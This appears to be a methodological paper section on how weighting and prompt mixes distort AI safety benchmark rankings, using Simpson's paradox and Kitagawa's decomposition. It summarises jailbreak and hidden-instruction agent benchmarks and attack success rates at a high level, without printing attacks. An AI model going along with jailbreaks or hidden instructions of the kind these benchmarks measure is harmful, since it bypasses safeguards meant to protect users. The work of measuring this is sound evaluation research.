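### Are strong models simply safer everywhere?

A sceptic could accept the algebra and still doubt that weights matter much in practice. Developers who train their models carefully against one hazard usually do so against the others too. If the safer models are safer on every hazard, then by the no-reversal result, changing the weights won't change the ranking.

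Replacing ALERT's pooled scores with plain means of its 32 category scores leaves all ten models in the same order, even though the categories differ in size. Other weights could change the order, because in 14 pairs of models, each model outscores the other in at least one category. Llama 2 ranks first or ties for first under any weights, because it scores at least as high as every other model in every category.

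Many crossings are also too slight to matter. GPT-4 and Mixtral, an open model, cross only because Mixtral scores less than one point better on tobacco. If the other 31 categories were weighted equally, tobacco would need about 58% of the total weight to put Mixtral ahead, and no general safety benchmark would give it that much.

ALERT also contains a pair of models whose ranking would reverse under quite realistic weights. Mistral is safer than Zephyr in all eight hate categories and all three sexual ones, and Zephyr is safer in most of the others. Mistral's violation rate averages 10.2% over the hate categories, compared with 16.5% for Zephyr. Over the other 24 categories, the rates are 27.9% and 20.7%. ALERT ranks Zephyr higher, but if the categories within each of these two groups are weighted equally, Mistral overtakes it once hate has more than 53% of the weight. In MLCommons' trial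 benchmark, 63% of the prompts were about hate. At that weight, Mistral's rate would be 16.7% and Zephyr's 18.0%.

In the AIR 2024 figures, the sceptic's argument is weakest for models next to each other in the overall ranking. Ten of these 19 pairs cross, compared with 11% of pairs further apart and 15% of all pairs. We would expect this from the bound on $D$, since neighbours differ little overall and a modest spread in their category differences is enough to make some positive and others negative.

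Zhang found a similar pattern when varying the judge's instructions instead of the weights. The safest and least safe of six models kept their ranks under almost every wording, and most changes in order were among the other four.

So the objection is right about models that are far apart but much less convincing about close ones, and people often need a benchmark for close comparisons. A buyer rarely needs one to tell an excellent model from a terrible one, but may well have to choose between two near the top. Developers face even closer comparisons when they choose among versions of their own model. Zephyr is a further-trained version of Mistral, and the extra training evidently made it worse on hate and better on most other hazards.

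The weights can also influence what developers build. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an overall score that averages results within categories such as instruction-following and safety, then weights the categories equally. The developers used this score to compare variants of their model and as a target to improve. These categories are broad areas of performance rather than hazards, but the weights work the same way. If two variants each score higher in different categories, the weights help determine which one the developers keep working on.

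The assumption that safe models are safe everywhere also looks weaker for AI agents, which act through tools such as email and web browsers. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compares four agent-safety benchmarks and finds that their safety rankings diverge. In one benchmark, users ask for harm outright. Two others hide malicious instructions in material the agent reads, and the fourth creates incentives to break rules. The paper argues that refusing a harmful request and resisting hidden instructions require different abilities, so a model can be good at one and poor at the other.

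These benchmarks use different scoring methods and test environments, which must explain some of the disagreement. Still, if a developer pooled such tests into one agent-safety score, there would probably be some pairs of models in which each did better on a different kind of test. The number of test cases of each kind could then decide which model scored higher overall.

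## How a system can be safer in every category and worse overall

Models A and B answered the same 1,000 prompts, so changing the weights could reverse their order only because each had a lower violation rate than the other on at least one hazard. But if two systems answer different prompts, one can have the lower violation rate in every hazard category and still have the higher pooled rate.

Consider a new hypothetical pair, System A and System B. Each answers 1,000 prompts about fraud and sexual content, but in different proportions.

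| Hazard category | System A: violations | System A: rate | System B: violations | System B: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 4 of 200 | 2% | 32 of 800 | 4% |
| Sexual content | 160 of 800 | 20% | 50 of 200 | 25% |
| All prompts | 164 of 1,000 | 16.4% | 82 of 1,000 | 8.2% |

System A does better than System B on both hazards, yet its pooled rate is exactly twice as high. This is because both systems do much worse on sexual content than on fraud, and sexual content makes up 80% of System A's prompts but only 20% of System B's. A buyer who saw only the pooled rates would pick System B, even though it did worse on both hazards.

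This is a Simpson's reversal. To define it exactly, let $a_k$ and $b_k$ be the two systems' rates in category $k$, and let $s_k$ and $t_k$ be that category's shares of their prompts. System A suffers a reversal if

$$a_k < b_k \ \text{ for every } k, \quad \text{and yet} \quad \sum_k s_k a_k > \sum_k t_k b_k.$$

Any single set of weights applied to both systems would favour System A.

A significance test does not reveal the problem. If the systems had the same pooled rate, a gap of 8.2 points would occur by chance less than once in ten million samples of this size, so the misleading comparison appears strongly supported. The gaps of 2 points on fraud and 5 points on sexual content are much weaker evidence, because gaps at least that large would occur more than one time in ten between equally safe systems.

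### From Yule to Berkeley

The British statistician G. Udny Yule described the underlying fallacy in *Notes on the Theory of Association of Attributes in Statistics* (1903). He imagined doctors testing a new antitoxin on men and women. If the disease kills a larger share of the women and the doctors give the antitoxin mostly to men, the antitoxin will seem to cure people even if it does nothing.

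Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics*, gives a similar example. A hospital has 100 male patients, of whom 30% die, and 100 female patients, of whom 60% die. Doctors try a new treatment on 80 of the men and 40 of the women, and publish the results without separating the sexes. If the treatment has no effect, 48 of the 120 treated patients die (40%), compared with 42 of the 80 untreated ones (52.5%). The apparent benefit of 12.5 percentage points comes entirely from the larger share of men among the treated.

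Yule's remedy was to treat the same proportion of each sex, which gives the treated and untreated groups the same mix of men and women. A benchmark can do the equivalent by testing every system on the same mix of hazards.

In Yule's examples, the combined data show a difference that exists in neither group. Edward Simpson's 1951 paper gives the opposite case, a treatment that helps both men and women but shows no benefit when their data are combined. None of these is a full reversal. In *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (2013), the computer scientist Judea Pearl credits Cohen and Nagel with the first full reversal, in 1934. Blyth named the paradox after Simpson in 1972.

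The best-known example comes from the University of California, Berkeley, where graduate departments admitted about 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants for the fall of 1973. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, calculated that 277 fewer women were admitted than if both sexes had the same chance of admission. But of the 85 departments they could test, only four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined shortfall of 26. Six admitted significantly fewer men, with a combined shortfall of 64.

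This happened because women tended to apply to departments that were hard for anyone to enter. Bickel and colleagues calculated how many women each department would be expected to admit and added up the results. Berkeley had admitted 60 more women than that total.

The Berkeley admissions data aren't strictly a Simpson's reversal either, because men had the higher admission rate in some departments. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, a University of Pennsylvania teaching page, gives figures for the six largest departments, which together admitted 45% of the men and 30% of the women. Women had the higher admission rate in four of them and men in two. About half of the men had applied to the two departments with the highest admission rates, compared with 7% of the women. Weighting each department's rates for men and women by its total number of applicants gives women an average admission rate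 of 43% and men 39%, according to the same page.

Bickel and colleagues' method also works for Systems A and B, which have 246 violations between them. If we ignore the hazard categories, we expect half of these, 123, to come from System A. It actually has 164, which is 41 more than expected. If we instead calculate the expected number for each category and add them up, we get 175, so System A has 11 fewer violations than expected. This is modest evidence that System A is safer, since chance would produce a difference of that size about one time in twenty.

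### When a reversal is possible

A Simpson's reversal requires different prompt mixes, since a shared mix gives both systems the same weights. Different mixes aren't sufficient, however. System A's pooled rate can't exceed its highest category rate, and System B's can't fall below its lowest, so a reversal also requires

$$\max_k a_k > \min_k b_k.$$

In the example, these rates are 20% and 4%. Whenever the inequality holds, a reversal can occur if nearly all of System A's prompts come from its worst category and nearly all of System B's come from its best. The misleading gap can then come close to the difference between the two rates, here 16 points. Roughly, a reversal is possible if hazards differ in difficulty by more than the systems differ in safety.

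The mixes don't have to be as lopsided as in the example. If fraud still makes up 20% of System A's prompts, System A looks worse overall once fraud makes up more than 41% of System B's.

Yule also derived a formula for the false association that pooling creates. In benchmark terms, suppose two equally safe systems have the same rates, $r_1$ and $r_2$, in two categories. Their pooled rates then differ by

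$$(s_1 - t_1)(r_1 - r_2),$$

the difference in mix times the difference in difficulty. The gap disappears if the mixes are the same or if the two categories are equally hard. Close competitors are therefore the easiest to put in the wrong order, because even a small gap of this kind can outweigh a real difference between them.

This reversal could happen with real models. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, about 6% of the prompts were plain, and Qwen3.5-397B did better than MiniMax-M2.5 on both plain and disguised prompts. If someone had tested MiniMax on a version with more than 21% plain prompts and compared the result with Qwen's original score, MiniMax would have looked safer.

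In fact, both models answered the same prompts and no reversal occurred. None of the safety studies discussed here documents a full Simpson's reversal. One could easily go unnoticed, because detecting it requires category rates for both systems, and a report that gives only a pooled rate omits them.

It is also hard to say how common reversals should be. Silver (2026), in *Beyond Popular Science*, cites a calculation by Pavlides and Perlman for tables with two treatments, two outcomes and two groups. If all such tables are equally likely, about one in 60 contains a reversal, and the share falls as the number of groups grows. That figure doesn't carry over to benchmarks, because their results aren't random tables. Reversals can't occur when systems are tested on the same prompts, but they could be far more common than one in 60 when closely matched systems are tested on very different mixes.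 Partial reversals like Berkeley's are probably more common than full ones, since they don't require one system to win every category.

### How prompt mixes come to differ

The mix of hazards in a benchmark can change between versions. Hate made up 63% of the prompts in MLCommons' trial version but only a twelfth in version 1.0. If a developer tests an old model on an old set of prompts and a new model on a new set, the new model can have a worse pooled rate even if it is safer on every hazard. This can happen when the new set has a larger share of prompts on hazards that models handle badly.

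The same thing can happen when a comparison table combines scores from different papers. A quarter of HarmBench's text prompts are about copyright, while SORRY-Bench spreads its prompts evenly over 44 topics. Prompt sets also differ in how harmful their prompts are. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. In some categories, including adult content, the earlier study had recorded success rates of 80% to 94% without any jailbreak. One of the adult-content prompts asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which a chatbot can give without breaking any reasonable rule. A model tested on many such prompts will look dangerous next to one tested on clearly harmful requests.

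Red teams, the people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, often choose their own targets. Testers who discover that System A fails on sexual content will probably keep trying sexual content, while those attacking System B may spend their time on something else. The mix of hazards tested then depends on the system and on who tested it. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that much red teaming isn't meant to measure anything and is valuable for the examples of failure it finds. The uneven mix becomes a problem when someone divides successful attacks by attempts and compares the result with another system's.

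If a developer audits real conversations instead, the mix of hazards depends on the users. A companion app will get more sexual requests than a coding assistant even if both run on the same model, so that model could have very different pooled rates in the two products.

Even when two systems answer the same prompts, their scores can cover different mixes of hazards if the grading model fails on some responses. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), leaves a response out of its averages if the grading model returns no readable verdict. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four responses: one is correct, one is incorrect, one makes the scoring crash and one gets no readable verdict. Inspect reports an accuracy of 50%, because only the first two count. This default is sensible, since counting a grading failure as a wrong answer would lower the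 tested model's score for an error it didn't make.

Missing verdicts distort a comparison when they are unevenly distributed. Suppose Systems A and B each answer 500 prompts about fraud and 500 about sexual content, with the same category rates as before. Their pooled rates are 11% and 14.5%. Now suppose the grading model often fails on explicit text and gives no verdict on 300 of System B's responses about sexual content. System B now has 70 violations in 700 responses, or 10%, and looks safer than System A.

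That calculation assumes that the missing responses resemble the others in their category. If they are mostly the worst ones, System B's rate on sexual content is too low as well, and comparing category by category won't correct it. The order also reverses only when many verdicts are missing, in this case those for more than half of System B's responses about sexual content. An evaluator can check whether the failures cluster in one category, because Inspect records how many responses it scored and failed to score, along with reasons for individual failures.

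*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* is a good example of how to handle unmatched prompts. The Microsoft researchers sent 289 of their 1,250 prompts to GPT-4 and the other 961 to GPT-5.1. They state that these data don't support an unadjusted comparison of the two models because the prompts weren't matched.

Their own results justify the caution. Of the prompts with harmful sexual content, 24.9% led to a response that was also harmful in that category, compared with 7.3% to 11.3% in the other three categories. If models A and B were equally safe and both had these rates, but A's prompt set had a share of sexual prompts 20 percentage points higher and a share of hate prompts 20 points lower, A's pooled rate would be about 3.5 points higher. In a separate test on public data, the researchers gave the same 600 prompts to six models so they could compare the models prompt by prompt.

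### When two attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues turn this caution into a general argument. They study attack success rates, the share of harmful goals that testers get a system to fulfil. They treat the observed rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as a survival rate in a clinical trial estimates the chances of patients outside the trial. In the simplest case, with one attempt per prompt, that probability is

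$$\alpha = \Pr_{p \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\text{the response to prompt } p \text{ meets the criteria for success}\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of harmful goals, which covers both the hazards and the particular requests within each. The definition also depends on the success criteria and the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows and can do.

Two attack success rates support a conclusion about relative safety if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each observed rate is a valid estimate of its own probability. System A's 16.4% and System B's 8.2% may both be excellent estimates, but the probabilities they estimate are not worth comparing because they are based on different distributions of goals. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such cases to a medical study that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on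 the old one. Adding more patients would make both figures more precise but would not make them comparable.

Their main example concerns the number of attempts rather than the mix of prompts. An earlier study reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two jailbreaking methods, but the first could draw on 392 responses to each prompt and the second on only one. If a single attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 attempts will succeed about 98% of the time, so the first method would have a high success rate even if it only tried repeatedly.

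Two evaluations must estimate the same quantity to be comparable, but their procedures can differ. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that repeating the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. If a developer has trained a new model on the benchmark's prompts, running them again no longer measures what it did before. Fresh prompts from the same distribution would be better, and a tester can keep the mix constant by fixing the number of prompts in each category.

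Identical prompts don't guarantee a fair comparison either, because the judge may make different mistakes on different systems. In one of the paper's examples, two systems each have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each. The measured success rates are 46% for the first and 60% for the second, because the judge misses more real successes on the first and counts more failures as successes on the second.

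Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which, with a rule-based judge, jailbreaks succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%. The reversal came from the judge rather than the mix of prompts, so it isn't a Simpson's reversal.

### Which comparison to trust

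System A has better category rates, but System B has a better pooled rate. According to Pearl, we can't decide which to believe from the numbers alone, because the answer depends on what caused the mixes to differ.

In Pearl's example, 40 patients take a drug and 40 don't. Half of the patients who take it recover, compared with 40% of the others, so the drug seems to help. But it seems to harm both men (60% recover with it and 70% without) and women (20% with it and 30% without). Men recover more often whether or not they take the drug, and they make up 30 of the 40 patients who take it. A drug doesn't change anyone's sex, so we should trust the separate rates and avoid the drug.

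Now suppose that the same numbers describe patients whose blood pressure was low or high after treatment, and that the drug works partly by lowering blood pressure. Comparing only patients with equal blood pressure would leave out part of the drug's effect. If the patients who took the drug don't otherwise differ from those who didn't, the overall rates are the right ones to compare.

The hazard category in a benchmark usually corresponds to the patient's sex, because the tester decides which prompts each system gets and the system has no influence on that decision. Pearl's "sure-thing" theorem says that an action that makes an event more likely in every subgroup also makes it more likely overall, provided that the action doesn't change the relative sizes of the subgroups. The same holds for making an event less likely. Replacing System B with System A reduces violations on both hazards,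 so it also reduces the total if the requests stay the same. On System B's mix of requests, System A would have an overall violation rate of 5.6%.

The proviso can fail once real users are involved. Suppose a company replaces System B with System A in its chatbot, and System A writes much better romantic fiction. Users might ask for more of it, raising the share of requests for sexual content from 20% to 80%. The company's violation rate would double from 8.2% to 16.4%, even though the new system handles each kind of request better than the old one. The pooled rates correctly measure how the switch affected the company's violation rate, because the change in requests is one of the effects of switching. The category rates are still the right way to compare how well the two systems handle a given kind of request.

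The mix of live requests usually has other causes too. System A may get more sexual requests because its maker advertises it as a companion. If so, System B's customers would make the same requests after moving to System A. When both causes apply, neither set of rates measures the effect of switching. A company could measure that effect by randomly assigning users to the two systems and comparing the violation rates. The two groups would be alike at the start, so any later difference in what they ask would be due to the systems.

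Red-team results are harder to interpret. If testers concentrate on sexual content because System A is weak there, and real attackers would do the same, the pooled rate measures how often people succeed when they look for weak spots. If the testers happened to specialise in sexual content, the pooled rate mostly reflects who was on the team. Developers could tell these cases apart more easily if testers recorded why they chose their targets.

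Category rates can also mislead, because each category contains a mixture of prompts. Pearl describes an imaginary study in which students who smoke get higher grades than those who don't. Among students of the same age, the smokers get lower grades. Among students of the same age and parental income, they get higher grades again. Similarly, System A's 200 fraud prompts might be mostly crude requests for phishing emails that any system would refuse, while System B's 800 include many subtle ones. System A's lower rate on fraud would then be weak evidence that it is safer, and comparing the systems category by category wouldn't reveal the problem unless someone had recorded how subtle each prompt was. If both systems answer the same prompts, they face the same mix of every feature, including features nobody recorded.

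## Separating a change in behaviour from a change in the prompts

System A's pooled rate is 8.2 points higher than System B's, although System A has the lower rate on both fraud and sexual content. The difference in prompts must therefore account for more than the whole gap, because the difference in behaviour alone would give System A the lower pooled rate. Demographers face the same problem with death rates, since a town with many pensioners can have a higher death rate than a younger town even if its people are healthier at every age.

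### Kitagawa's decomposition

Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published a method for splitting such gaps in 1955. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, restate it in modern notation. With category rates $a_k$ and $b_k$ and prompt shares $s_k$ and $t_k$ as before, category $k$ adds $s_k a_k$ to System A's pooled rate and $t_k b_k$ to System B's. The difference between these can be rewritten as

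$$s_k a_k - t_k b_k = \frac{s_k + t_k}{2}\,(a_k - b_k) + \frac{a_k + b_k}{2}\,(s_k - t_k).$$

To check this, multiply out the right-hand side. The cross terms $s_k b_k$ and $t_k a_k$ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. Adding up the categories gives

$$P_A - P_B = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{s_k + t_k}{2}\,(a_k - b_k)}_{\text{rate effect}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{a_k + b_k}{2}\,(s_k - t_k)}_{\text{mix effect}}.$$

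The *rate effect* is the part of the gap that comes from different category rates, and the *mix effect* is the part that comes from different prompt mixes. The calculation for Systems A and B follows, with differences and effects in percentage points.

| Hazard category | Average share | Rate difference | Rate effect | Average rate | Share difference | Mix effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 50% | −2 | −1.0 | 3% | −60 | −1.8 |
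| Sexual content | 50% | −5 | −2.5 | 22.5% | +60 | +13.5 |
| Total | | | −3.5 | | | +11.7 |

System A's better behaviour lowers its pooled rate by 3.5 points relative to System B's, but its harder mix of prompts raises the rate by 11.7 points, leaving it 8.2 points higher than System B's.

The mix effects of the separate categories are easy to misread because the shares must add up to 100%, so one can't fall without another rising. Getting few fraud prompts hurt System A, despite the −1.8 for fraud, because prompts about sexual content took their place and those draw far more violations. An analyst can get sensible figures for each category by first subtracting the mean of the two average rates, 12.75%, from both. The total stays at 11.7, but each category now contributes 5.85.

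Kitagawa's method needs only rates and shares. Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that researchers can therefore use it without access to individual records, which helps when those records are confidential. A benchmark maker that keeps its prompts secret could still publish these rates and shares.

Economists often use a regression method, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, for the same purpose. According to Oaxaca and Sierminska, it gives the same answer as Kitagawa's decomposition if the outcome is yes or no, the explanatory variables are sets of categories, and the regression is ordinary linear regression. Violations sorted by hazard meet the first two conditions.

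### Why the split depends on the convention

Kitagawa's formula uses the average of the two systems' shares and the average of their rates. An analyst could instead start from System B and change the rates and the mix one at a time. With System B's mix, System A would have a rate of 5.6%, compared with System B's 8.2%, so the rate effect is −2.6 points. With System A's mix and its own category rates, System B would have a rate of 20.8%, so the mix effect is +12.6 points. The two effects add up to 10.0 points, which is 1.8 points more than the actual difference between the systems.

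The missing −1.8 is an interaction term, $\sum_k (s_k - t_k)(a_k - b_k)$. System A's advantage is larger on sexual content than on fraud, and its prompts are mostly about sexual content. This extra benefit arises only when the rates and the prompt mix change together, so it can't be attributed to either change alone.

| Convention | Rate effect | Mix effect | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
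| System B as the base | −2.6 | +12.6 | −1.8 | +8.2 |
| System A as the base | −4.4 | +10.8 | +1.8 | +8.2 |
| Averages of both | −3.5 | +11.7 | none | +8.2 |

Kitagawa also described a version with a separate interaction term. Her averaged version splits the interaction equally between the other two effects, which treats both systems alike, but nothing in the data requires an equal split. If one of the mixes resembles the requests a company's chatbot gets, the company has a good reason to hold that mix fixed.

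The rate effect favours System A under every convention in the table because System A is better in both categories. If each system is better in some categories, the sign of the rate effect can depend on the convention. Suppose model A answers its original 1,000 prompts, while model B answers a version with equal numbers of prompts on hate, fraud and weapons. Model A's pooled rate is 3.4% and model B's is 3.7%. The rate effect favours model A by 1.2 points using model A's mix, but it favours model B by 5.0 points using model B's mix and by 1.9 points using the average of the two mixes. An analyst who reports only one of these figures should say which mix they used.

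### Mix effects that nobody notices

*Visualizing Statistical Mix Effects and Simpson's Paradox* (Armstrong and Wattenberg, 2014) treats Simpson's paradox as the extreme case of a common problem. Its main example is American wages. Between 2000 and 2013, the median weekly wage rose by 0.9% after inflation, but it fell in all four education groups, by between 1.2% and 7.9%. Over the same period, the number of employed people with at least a bachelor's degree grew by a third, while the number without a high-school diploma fell by about a fifth, so the workforce shifted towards the better-paid groups.

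Armstrong and Wattenberg argue that mix effects can be more dangerous when there is no reversal, because nothing looks wrong. For example, suppose a developer's old test is half fraud and half sexual content, and its model has violation rates of 4% on fraud and 20% on sexual content. The new test is 80% fraud, and the new model's rates are 3% and 18%. The pooled rate falls from 12% to 6%, and both category rates improve, so the developer might well announce that it has halved unsafe responses. By Kitagawa's method, the rate effect accounts for only 1.35 of the 6 points, and the easier mix of prompts accounts for the rest.

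Bar charts can hide this because they usually show the rates without the shares. Armstrong and Wattenberg designed a "comet chart" that shows both. The horizontal axis shows a category's weight, the vertical axis shows its rate, and each category is a streak that thickens from its old position to its new one. A black streak shows the overall rate. If the chart ran from System B to System A, the fraud streak would point left and slightly down, the sexual content streak would point right and down, and the black streak would point straight up. A reader would see at once that the overall rate moves in the opposite direction from the rates for these two categories.

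The chart's designers tried it with financial analysts at a large company. One analyst found a change in mix so large that it invalidated the company's high-level goals, which had to be reset. The testers were volunteers, and many knew one of the designers, so this is weak evidence that the chart works better than other methods. The paper also warns that no adjustment can determine what a change means. Sometimes the important question is why the mix is shifting, as it would be if a chatbot's users suddenly began asking for more help with fraud.

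### What can end up in the rate effect

Like the search for a reversal, the decomposition requires category rates for both sides of the comparison. It also fails when a category exists in only one version, because there is no second rate to subtract or average. This is a serious gap when benchmarks add categories. MLCommons tested seven hazards in its 2024 trial version and added five more in AILuminate version 1.0, for a total of twelve. An analyst could compare the two versions on the seven shared hazards, but this would leave out 42% of the prompts in the newer one.

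The decomposition also can't correct for a change between versions in the shares of crude and subtle prompts within a category. Suppose a model complies with 1% of crude fraud requests and 9% of subtle ones. If the old version has three crude requests for each subtle one, the fraud rate is 3%. If the new version reverses that ratio, the same model has a fraud rate of 7%. Kitagawa's method, applied by hazard, counts the increase as a rate effect even though the model hasn't changed. If the benchmark makers had labelled each prompt as crude or subtle, the same method could use those labels to count the increase as a mix effect.

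The rate effect, which Oaxaca and Sierminska label "residual", is therefore whatever remains after accounting for the recorded categories. It can include a real change in behaviour, but also the effects of a new judge or harder prompts.

### From 19.8 points to 7.6

MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark measures how much less safe systems become when someone tries to get past their safeguards. Testers send each prompt in plain form and in versions rewritten with known jailbreaks. They then subtract the share of safe responses to the rewritten prompts from the share for the plain ones. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) reported an average drop of 19.8 percentage points for version 0.5, from 79.9% safe to 60.1%. In October 2026, Maple and colleagues reported a drop of only 7.57 points for version 1.0.

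Maple and colleagues warn against concluding from the figures that systems became much harder to jailbreak in a year, because the systems, the original prompts, the attacks and the judge all changed.

The mix of hazards explains almost none of the fall of about 12 points. Version 1.0 dropped specialized advice, one of the twelve hazards in version 0.5, but the plain average for version 0.5 is still 19.8 points without that category. Both versions in effect weight their hazards equally, so the mix effect across the eleven shared hazards is about zero, and Kitagawa's method would attribute the whole fall to the rate effect. The fall can't be read as a change in how any model behaves, however, because the two versions tested different sets of models.

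Hazards can matter a great deal for individual results even when changes in the mix of hazards explain little of the change in the overall rate. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* gives a parallel example. Race may help predict who is poor, but if the population's racial composition barely changes between two years, race explains little of the change in the poverty rate.

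The mix of systems probably matters much more. Version 1.0 tested eight, of which three are small (up to 31 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model) and five are larger. The small ones had an average drop of about 21 points. If all eight count equally, the average for the larger ones must be about

$$\frac{8 \times 7.57 - 3 \times 21}{5} \approx -0.5 \text{ points}.$$

Because the 21 is rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.8. Anywhere in that range, the larger systems were on average about as safe under attack as on plain prompts, and the overall figure of 7.57 describes neither group well.

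The weights behind this average drop are partly accidental, because MLCommons had aimed for five systems of each size, but two of the ten it selected dropped out when the company hosting them changed its offering. If the two size classes had equal weight, the same results would give an average drop of about 10.3 points.

Readers would need to know how many of the earlier systems were small to work out how much of the fall since version 0.5 comes from the mix of systems, but Goel and colleagues kept all 39 anonymous. They started from the top 100 open-weight models on a public leaderboard, tested those that were easiest to run and skipped any that failed. Maple and colleagues chose theirs by number of downloads, with at most one per company in each size class.

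Version 1.0's averages for small and larger systems allow a rough estimate of how much of the 12-point fall the change in the mix of systems could explain. If half of the 39 earlier systems were small, it would explain less than 3 points. If four fifths were small, it would explain about 9. To explain the whole fall, about 37 of the 39 would have to be small, which seems unlikely for a selection from the top of a leaderboard. All 39 became less safe under attack, whereas three of the five larger systems in version 1.0 became safer. Either version 0.5 included few systems like those three, or its attacks and judge produced worse results for such systems.

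The original prompts changed too. MLCommons used 1,200 for version 0.5, while Maple and colleagues used 264 and screened them first. They kept prompts that had drawn unsafe responses from at least two of twelve systems, favoured those that most of the twelve had handled safely, and then picked short, direct ones that were easy to disguise. This screening makes sense for a study of jailbreaks, but it can make every category easier or harder without changing its share of the prompts. Plain prompts about violent crimes drew unsafe responses 24.8% of the time in version 0.5 and 1.6% in version 1.0. Some of that difference may come from the systems or the judge rather than the prompts, and a decomposition by hazard can't separate the three.

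The average unsafe rate under attack also depends on the mix of attacks. Goel and colleagues gave every tactic the same weight and noted that including weak ones makes the average drop smaller. In version 1.0, role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, compared with 12% to 15% for several other types. Replacing one of these weaker attacks, out of eleven in total, with one as effective as the role-play attacks would raise the average unsafe rate by about two percentage points.

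The judges' published error rates can't be used to correct the averages either. In tests against human labels, the version 0.5 judge wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe responses and the version 1.0 judge wrongly flagged 37.9%. At that rate, the version 1.0 judge would have flagged at least 37.9% of the benchmark's responses even if all of them were safe, but it flagged only 18.65% under attack. The test responses must therefore have been harder to judge than those in the benchmark as a whole.

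MLCommons could separate some of these causes by also running the eight newer systems through version 0.5. The choice of systems could not then explain any difference between their results on the two versions. Swapping the judge, the attacks and the original prompts one at a time would show how much each contributes, although the estimates could again depend on the order of the swaps.

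## What equal numbers of prompts fix and what they leave

Both of MLCommons' jailbreak benchmarks gave every hazard the same weight. The simplest way to do this is to include the same number of prompts in each category.

AILuminate version 1.0 has two sets of 12,000 prompts, one for developers to practise on and a confidential one for official grades. Ghosh and colleagues report that each set has 1,000 prompts per hazard. For version 1.0 of the jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons took 24 prompts for each of 11 hazards from the practice set. SORRY-Bench has ten prompts per category. Its first version, from June 2024, had 45 categories and 450 prompts, but the researchers later dropped "Impersonation", leaving 44 categories and 440 prompts. Some recent papers still describe the older version, including *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), which also uses HEx-PHI, another balanced set, with 30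 prompts in each of 11 categories.

With equal counts, every prompt share is $1/K$, so the pooled rate equals the equal-category average. Using 24 prompts per hazard gives the same weights as using 1,000, but the rates are less precise.

The jailbreak benchmark's results confirm this. Maple and colleagues report each hazard's violation rate on the plain prompts (the baseline) and under attack. Eight systems each answered 24 plain prompts per hazard, so multiplying a hazard's baseline rate by 192 gives its number of violations on those prompts.

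| Hazard category | Baseline rate | Violations in 192 responses | Share of all baseline violations | Rate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 39 | 16.7% | 17.67% |
| Hate | 17.71% | 34 | 14.5% | 21.79% |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 34 | 14.5% | 20.60% |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 27 | 11.5% | 22.66% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 27 | 11.5% | 16.05% |
| Defamation | 11.46% | 22 | 9.4% | 19.74% |
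| Nonviolent crimes | 8.85% | 17 | 7.3% | 20.45% |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29% | 14 | 6.0% | 16.87% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 10 | 4.3% | 14.78% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 7 | 3.0% | 17.85% |
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 3 | 1.3% | 16.67% |
| All hazards | 11.08% | 234 of 2,112 | 100% | 18.65% |

The plain mean of the eleven baseline rates is 11.08%, the same as 234 violations divided by 2,112 responses. The mean of the eleven rates under attack is 18.65%, which also matches the published total.

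Equal prompt counts prevent accidents like the one in MLCommons' trial benchmark, where hate accounted for 63% of the prompts. With equal counts, simply dividing total violations by total prompts gives every category the same weight. An evaluator with unequal counts can get the same weighting by averaging the categories' violation rates.

### Equal weights are a judgement too

Xie and colleagues balanced SORRY-Bench because failures on neglected topics can be as severe as failures on common ones. That is a good reason to test every topic properly, but a weaker one for giving all 44 topics the same weight in a total score, which makes sense only if failures on all of them are about equally bad.

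The SORRY-Bench researchers don't seem to consider all its categories equally important. Their *Dataset Card for SORRY-Bench Dataset (2025/03)* (2025) describes the first 24, which cover hate speech and crimes, as usually considered more prominent. It also invites users to leave out categories they find permissible, such as legal advice.

People who build indices of countries' performance have long argued about equal weights. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) points out that equal weighting still assigns weights, and that it can hide a lack of evidence or agreement about the right ones. It also describes the weights in an average as trade-offs, because a gain on one component can offset a loss on another. If a chatbot's violation rate falls by five points on specialized advice and rises by five points on child sexual exploitation, its AILuminate score stays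 the same, though few people would accept that trade if asked directly.

Equal weights do have a defence when nobody knows the right ones. Suppose the right weights could be anything at all. The most weight that would ever have to move to correct a set of weights $w$ is

$$1 - \min_k w_k,$$

which happens when all the weight belongs on the category that currently has the least. Equal weights make the smallest weight as large as possible, so they minimise this worst case. With seven hazards, at most 86% of the weight would have to move, compared with 96% for the prompt shares in the trial benchmark. But this is an argument from complete ignorance, and most people know at least that a missing disclaimer is less serious than help with a nerve agent.

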